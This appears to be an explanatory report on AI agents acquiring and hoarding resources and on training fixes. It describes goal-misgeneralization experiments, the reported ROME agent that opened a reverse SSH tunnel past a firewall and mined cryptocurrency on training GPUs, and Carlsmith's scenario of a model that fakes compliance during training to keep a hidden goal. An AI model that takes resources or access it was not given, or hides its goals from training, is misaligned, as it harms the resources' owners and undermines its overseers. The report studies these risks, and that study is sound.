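Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this was easier to learn because collecting keys gave more frequent feedback than opening chests. The result shows that an agent can keep gathering a resource after it stops being useful, if the resource was always scarce in training. But keys did not carry over between levels, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would have saved any for a later episode.

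### A language model and a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. They gave it a text map of a small maze and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They did not train it on the task.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves took it closer to the key. It still reached the goal 98.9% of the time. Some of the pickups may have been accidents, since the model collected the key just by entering the key's square.

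In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key 67.3% of the time, whereas an agent with no preference should collect it about half the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts with the key present and 75.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance in samples of about 100.

This attraction is much weaker than the one Langosco and colleagues found, and it may have a different cause. GPT-OSS-20B could have learned from human text, including descriptions of games, that keys are worth picking up. The test therefore shows that a language model can be drawn to a resource it doesn't need, but it doesn't show that rationing within long tasks caused the attraction.

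Evidence on how far trained habits spread is mixed. Training on *AllocBench*'s abstract budgeting problem did not always carry over to real tools, but OpenAI believes that its agents' habit of sharing messages without authorisation came from training with an official collaboration tool.

### The ROME agent

ROME, an agent built by teams linked to Alibaba, is a more dramatic case of an agent apparently acquiring resources. It reportedly used GPUs to mine cryptocurrency without authorization, an incident its developers describe in *Let It Flow* (2025). The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* reports that ROME has 30 billion parameters, with roughly 3 billion active at a time.

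The first sign was a burst of alerts from Alibaba Cloud's firewall about traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital currency through large amounts of calculation. The developers at first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred across several training runs, during episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the logs, the developers saw that the agent had started the tool calls and run the code that led to the traffic.

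In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection made from inside the system that lets an outside computer get past the firewall. The developers also found that it had mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for training. The task prompts didn't ask for tunnelling or mining, and the tasks didn't require either.

The developers explain the behaviours as "instrumental side effects" of using tools freely under reinforcement learning. This suggests that mining was useful to the agent in some way, or that training reinforced it along with useful behaviour. One could test this by comparing the scores of attempts with and without mining, and by running the same tasks on the model from before reinforcement learning.

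Some of the evidence fits the explanation poorly. ROME's training gave each attempt a single score, so mining could be directly rewarded only if it raised the score of the same attempt. It is hard to see how digital coins would help an agent pass software tests, and mining takes computing power away from other work. A tunnel is easier to explain, since an outside connection might help the agent fetch a file. The developers also found no clear pattern in when the alerts occurred, but if training had been steadily reinforcing the behaviour, it should have become more common.

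The mining could have other explanations. Human text contains many accounts of intruders who mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers, and a model with access to a powerful server might repeat that pattern. The agent could also have started the code that led to the traffic by running a contaminated software package without knowing what was in it, although the developers present the mining as the agent's own doing.

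Even if ROME chose to mine, this doesn't show that it meant to use the proceeds in later tasks. The developers mention no plan for spending them in their account of the incident. Evidence of stockpiling could include an agent saving the password to a digital wallet where it could find it in later episodes, or looking for the money in a later episode.

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers responded by tightening restrictions on the model. They also built training tasks with hidden security hazards and examples of how to complete them safely. This training could teach an agent not to take resources without permission, but it might not affect an agent that only kept money it had been given.

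### Training against leftover resources

A more direct correction is to include training tasks in which saving resources at the end lowers the reward. For the coding agent, these could be jobs where a final test uses most of the remaining credit and often catches a serious bug.

Suppose keeping the credit lowers the reward by 0.3 in these tasks and has no effect in the others. If these tasks make up a share α of training, it lowers the average reward by 0.3α. The table shows how long the habit would take to fall from 99% to 50% in the one-weight model with a step size of 1.

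| Share of tasks where keeping credit lowers reward | Average loss | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The habit doesn't decline |
| 1% | 0.003 | About 36,000 |
| 10% | 0.03 | About 3,600 |
| 50% | 0.15 | About 720 |

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of correction in a new version of keys and chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the researchers varied the share that had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, the agents still collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the levels had surplus keys.

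Their theory helps explain why a few such levels may not be enough. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that gets a share α of levels completely wrong loses at most α on average. So if training stops within ε of the best possible average, it can produce an agent with the wrong goal whenever α is no greater than ε. For example, if 1% of tasks penalise hoarding and training gets within 0.02 of the best possible average, the agent may still hoard.

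The share needed varies between tasks. In one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' other mazes, about 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues studied agents in the game CoinRun that learned to head for the right-hand end of a level, where the coin was, rather than for the coin itself. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this problem. The corrective levels don't always have to cover every situation. In the version of CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could find coins anywhere in the level.

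Developers could also search for the most informative tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried methods that favour levels where the agent has high regret, meaning it scores far below the best possible score. An agent that wastes time on surplus keys has high regret on levels with many keys, so those levels come up more often. They prove that an agent within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best score on any mix of levels from the same range.

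In practice, this depends on knowing the best possible score. When the researchers calculated that score exactly, their most flexible method prevented over-collecting even when only one level in 100,000 had surplus keys. When they estimated it from the agent's past scores, the method did worse in keys and chests than ordinary training. The agent rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated the agent's shortfall there. Developers of coding agents would usually have to rely on estimates too, since nobody knows the best possible score on a realistic job.

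The method also assumes that the corrective tasks reward the right behavior, which is harder to ensure for money than for keys. If developers penalized the agent for every unspent dollar, it could avoid the penalty by renting a large machine and leaving it idle. It would be better to use tasks where spending improves the work. The agent may still leave $18 unspent when there is nothing useful to buy, but most account owners would want that. The aim is to stop it from doing worse work to save money. Correcting an agent that asks for more credit than it needs would require separate tasks in which asking for too much lowers the reward.

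Carlsmith proposes a similar correction for the gold-coin model. Developers could offer the model more coins later if it gives up some in the current episode, and train it to refuse. He is fairly optimistic about doing this before a model understands that it is in training, because a model that wants coins over all time would accept the offer and reveal its goal. Even without such offers, a model that spends effort on later coins will often collect fewer now.

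Carlsmith also gives reasons why this might fail. Training may leave in place goals that earn slightly less than the maximum reward, and the offers may not be varied enough to remove the longer goal everywhere. A greater problem is that a model that understands its training might refuse the offer so that training doesn't change its goal, then pursue later coins after training ends. A coding agent that reasoned this way would buy the final test in every training task and start hoarding credit once it was deployed. He thinks the correction could still work on a model that understands its training but has not yet begun acting on that understanding.

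This is a reason to introduce the corrective tasks early in reinforcement learning. Recent models may have some awareness of training even before then, because pretraining text includes many descriptions of how developers train and test AI systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were already trying to work out how an automatic scorer would judge them.
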